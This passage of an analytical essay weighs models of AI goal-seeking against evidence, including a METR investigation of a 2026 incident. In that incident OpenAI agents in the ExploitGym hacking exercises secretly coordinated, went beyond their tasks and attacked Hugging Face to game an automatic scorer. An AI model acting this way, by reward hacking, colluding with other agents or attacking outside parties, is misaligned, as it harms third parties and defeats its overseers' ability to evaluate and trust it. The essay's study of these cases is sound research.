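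Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took the models more reasoning or more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were less consistent with each other than shorter ones, but about as accurate.

Larger models weren't always more consistent. As Qwen3 models grew, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions but tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for before learning to reach it reliably.

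Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This conclusion goes well beyond their measurements. For example, the share of a model's error that comes from variance can rise while the variance itself falls. If a small model's squared error is 10, with 5 from variance, and a larger model's is 4, with 3 from variance, the share rises from 50 to 75 percent although the larger model's answers vary less.

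Whether a system's errors are mostly bias or mostly variance also doesn't show whether it has a goal. An archer who aims at the wrong target in a strong, gusty wind has a fixed goal, but most of her error may be variance. A student who has memorised the wrong formula gives the same wrong answer every time, but he isn't trying to get it wrong.

The measure also depends on what counts as success. In the software tasks, success meant passing a set of tests, so a model that always passed them without repairing the software would have no measured error. Hägele and colleagues recognise the general problem and think it was small in their own tasks. But they worry that where developers train for the wrong objective, the resulting bias would make up most of the error as models improve and other errors shrink.

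Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model moves from one state to the next as it produces text, and almost no possible system of this kind optimises a fixed objective. This resembles the argument that most randomly drawn goals favour staying switched on, but it counts against the idealised models rather than for them. Both arguments have the same weakness, because developers don't pick systems at random. Hägele and colleagues allow for this when they say that we shouldn't expect AI to act as an optimiser "without considerable effort", but AI companies put in a great deal of effort.

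### Even a perfect maximiser can be hard to predict

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that predicting what a system will do might not be easy even if it maximises expected utility and we know its utility function. Their agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. They also assume that it knows exactly what each decision does in the environment where we have watched it.

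In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, two with good blood pressure and three without. Treatment A cures one type from each group, while treatment B cures both types with good blood pressure and one type without. The AI's goal is to cure as many patients as possible, so it chooses B.

Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The AI may understand this drug's effects in either of two ways.

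| Situation | Types cured by A | Types cured by B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second drug, either world model | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | B |
| Second drug, first world model | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | B |
| Second drug, second world model | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | A |

Both world models fit everything we have seen. Nobody has observed how the three types with poor blood pressure would respond to either treatment if a drug corrected their blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about those responses. We can say only that it will expect B to cure anywhere from two fewer types to four more types than A.

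We can sometimes predict an AI's choice from its past behaviour. Suppose 90 patients in 100 already have good blood pressure, and treatment B cures 80 of those 90 while treatment A cures 30. Even if the AI believes that B would cure none of the other ten and A all of them, it expects 80 cures from B and 40 from A, so it will choose B. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out a decision in this way. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not what, we can't rule out any decision.

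These limits apply even when we know the AI's utility function. If the AI instead values something that only correlates with what we measure, the range of possible behaviour is wider. The result may also help explain why we can learn so little about a language model's essays from its choices between outcomes. Even if the fitted utilities were correct, we would still need to know whether the model expects the sponsor to pay and whether it thinks extra care would help it win.

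### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes the goals the agents seemed to pursue. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

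The agents that looked for ways to cheat their way to a pass from the automatic scorer had usually been given an exercise that was impossible by mistake. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

Much of this effort was probably unnecessary. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't included such a check. An observer who knew that the agents wanted to pass, but didn't know about this belief, would have expected them to submit their answers and stop.

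The evidence is limited because the investigators had incomplete records and read more than a thousand very long transcripts with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also inferred the motives of the agents they were studying partly from the reasoning those agents wrote down, which may not fully explain their behaviour.

### Which models foresaw the incident?

Instrumental convergence, the claim that some means are useful for a wide range of goals, predicted the behaviour quite well. Information, access to other computers, help from other agents and concealment are all useful for getting a pass. A commenter on a Planned Obsolescence blog post by one of the investigators similarly explained the incident as the work of a system trying very hard to complete its task. But this explanation starts from a particular goal and doesn't rely on theorems about randomly drawn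 goals.

The economic model of a worker who is paid for success and finds a way to fake it is an even closer match. An impossible task makes faking more attractive, because honest work cannot succeed. Economists could have predicted this much from the incentives, but only if they had included the fake in the list of possible actions, and the most harmful action here was an attack on another company. OpenAI had intended the evaluation to be what Savage called a small world, with a limited set of actions, but the agents found actions outside it.

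*The Hot Mess of AI* would have led us to expect a less organised failure than this one, in which hundreds of agents pursued the same aim for days and divided the work between them. But one incident can't refute a claim about what is likely, and the agents did waste a lot of effort on a check that apparently didn't exist. The incident also fits the paper's warning about badly specified objectives, since the agents consistently pursued a pass mark that no longer reflected the skill it was supposed to measure.

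Utilities fitted to preferences over lives saved and government policies would not have helped predict how an AI would behave in a hacking exercise, because they don't include the value it places on passing one. A more relevant experiment might have been to give agents impossible tasks and record how often they reported the problem, gave up or cheated.

None of these models predicted that agents would take risks for each other. METR reports that some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the group. Some of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, which could explain why an agent that cared only about its own score would be willing to take the risk, but not why it would want to help. Adding the others' success to each agent's utility function doesn't explain this either if we do it only after seeing them help.

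Training could have rewarded persistence so often that the agents kept going out of habit, without weighing up outcomes at all. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The answer would matter for prediction, because agents that cheat in order to pass should stop when cheating can no longer help them do so, whereas agents that persist out of habit might carry on.

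### Do AI systems pursue a single goal?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticised simple models of AI goals in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that people who think AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He wrote that the argument assumes AI systems are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", but that researchers at his company have found them far more psychologically complex. He accepts that AI could seek power, and offers what he considers a more moderate account of how that might happen.

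Some AI theorists reply that instrumental convergence describes real dynamics in markets, biology, games and computer security, whatever today's chatbots are like. They think a system that never seeks power in any form won't be capable enough to do what its makers most want. They add that even if somebody built such a system that was capable enough, somebody else could build a stronger one that did seek power.

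Amodei's defenders answer with the example of a programming agent. It might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software, yet still write the code, because training has shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code exists. People often act this way too. An experienced doctor may recognise the right treatment without comparing the consequences of every alternative. But nobody could put a person on the Moon by habit alone, so capable systems may need both habit and reasoning about consequences.

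Amodei and his critics are partly answering different questions. He asks how the systems that companies actually train will behave, while they ask what succeeds under strong competition. A company deciding whether to release its next model needs an answer to the first question, and evidence from markets or biology can't provide one without evidence about training. The critics' argument becomes more relevant over longer periods, as many developers try many designs and the most effective ones spread.

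The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each side. The agents had narrow exercises to do, and many of them went beyond them, so we can't rely on training to keep an agent to its task. But METR's explanation doesn't require an agent to carry a single goal from one task to the next, since the goal of passing the current exercise is enough.

### The charge that the theory cannot be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the company Mechanize, make a broader complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AI systems with preferences very different from ours, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory is "functionally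 unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what superintelligent AI will do, and nothing about earlier systems.

Some critics also object that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as very weak evidence of friendly goals, because many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly. The same reasoning would apply to a colleague who brings biscuits to the office, since a poisoner might do that as well as a generous person. We assume the colleague is generous unless we have specific evidence of a plot.

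This comparison is less reassuring than it looks. We trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison each other, and we have no such knowledge of superintelligent AI. But Barnett and colleagues are right that friendly and unfriendly behaviour can't both count in the theory's favour. If an AI's blackmail in an experiment is evidence of alien goals, then millions of ordinary, helpful conversations must be at least some evidence against them.

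The alternative that Barnett and colleagues propose, a theory of "human drives", has a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI systems cheated, flattered users or made antisemitic remarks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human behaviours and therefore support their theory. But people have done almost everything, from heroic rescues to mass murder, so the theory rules out very little unless it predicts which human behaviours AI will copy and how often.

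Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced people who like ice cream, though nobody could have predicted that. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only our genes, which don't store what a person learns during life, whereas training directly adjusts every number in a neural network. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, because the child will predictably come to condemn it too. This view predicts that developers will get something close to what they train for. The agents that cheated on ExploitGym are evidence against this if OpenAI trained them to respect the limits of their tasks, but not if training rewarded passing by any means.

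One critic of the essay objected that arguments about future AI have to be logical rather than empirical, because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. This is a good reason not to dismiss the arguments, but a valid argument can still have false premises. Engineers can predict that a bridge will collapse under 100 tonnes without loading it until it breaks, because the same theory correctly predicts how far it bends under 10 tonnes. Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case if their theory made similarly definite predictions about weaker AI systems.

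Another critic pointed out that an AI doesn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, since a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish motives could also be a disaster. Barnett and colleagues would probably answer that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, as cars and planes did, so developers will be able to find and correct problems. They expect the most plausible future risks to have precedents in existing systems, and they named reward hacking as one example, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers intended. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company while trying to reward hack.
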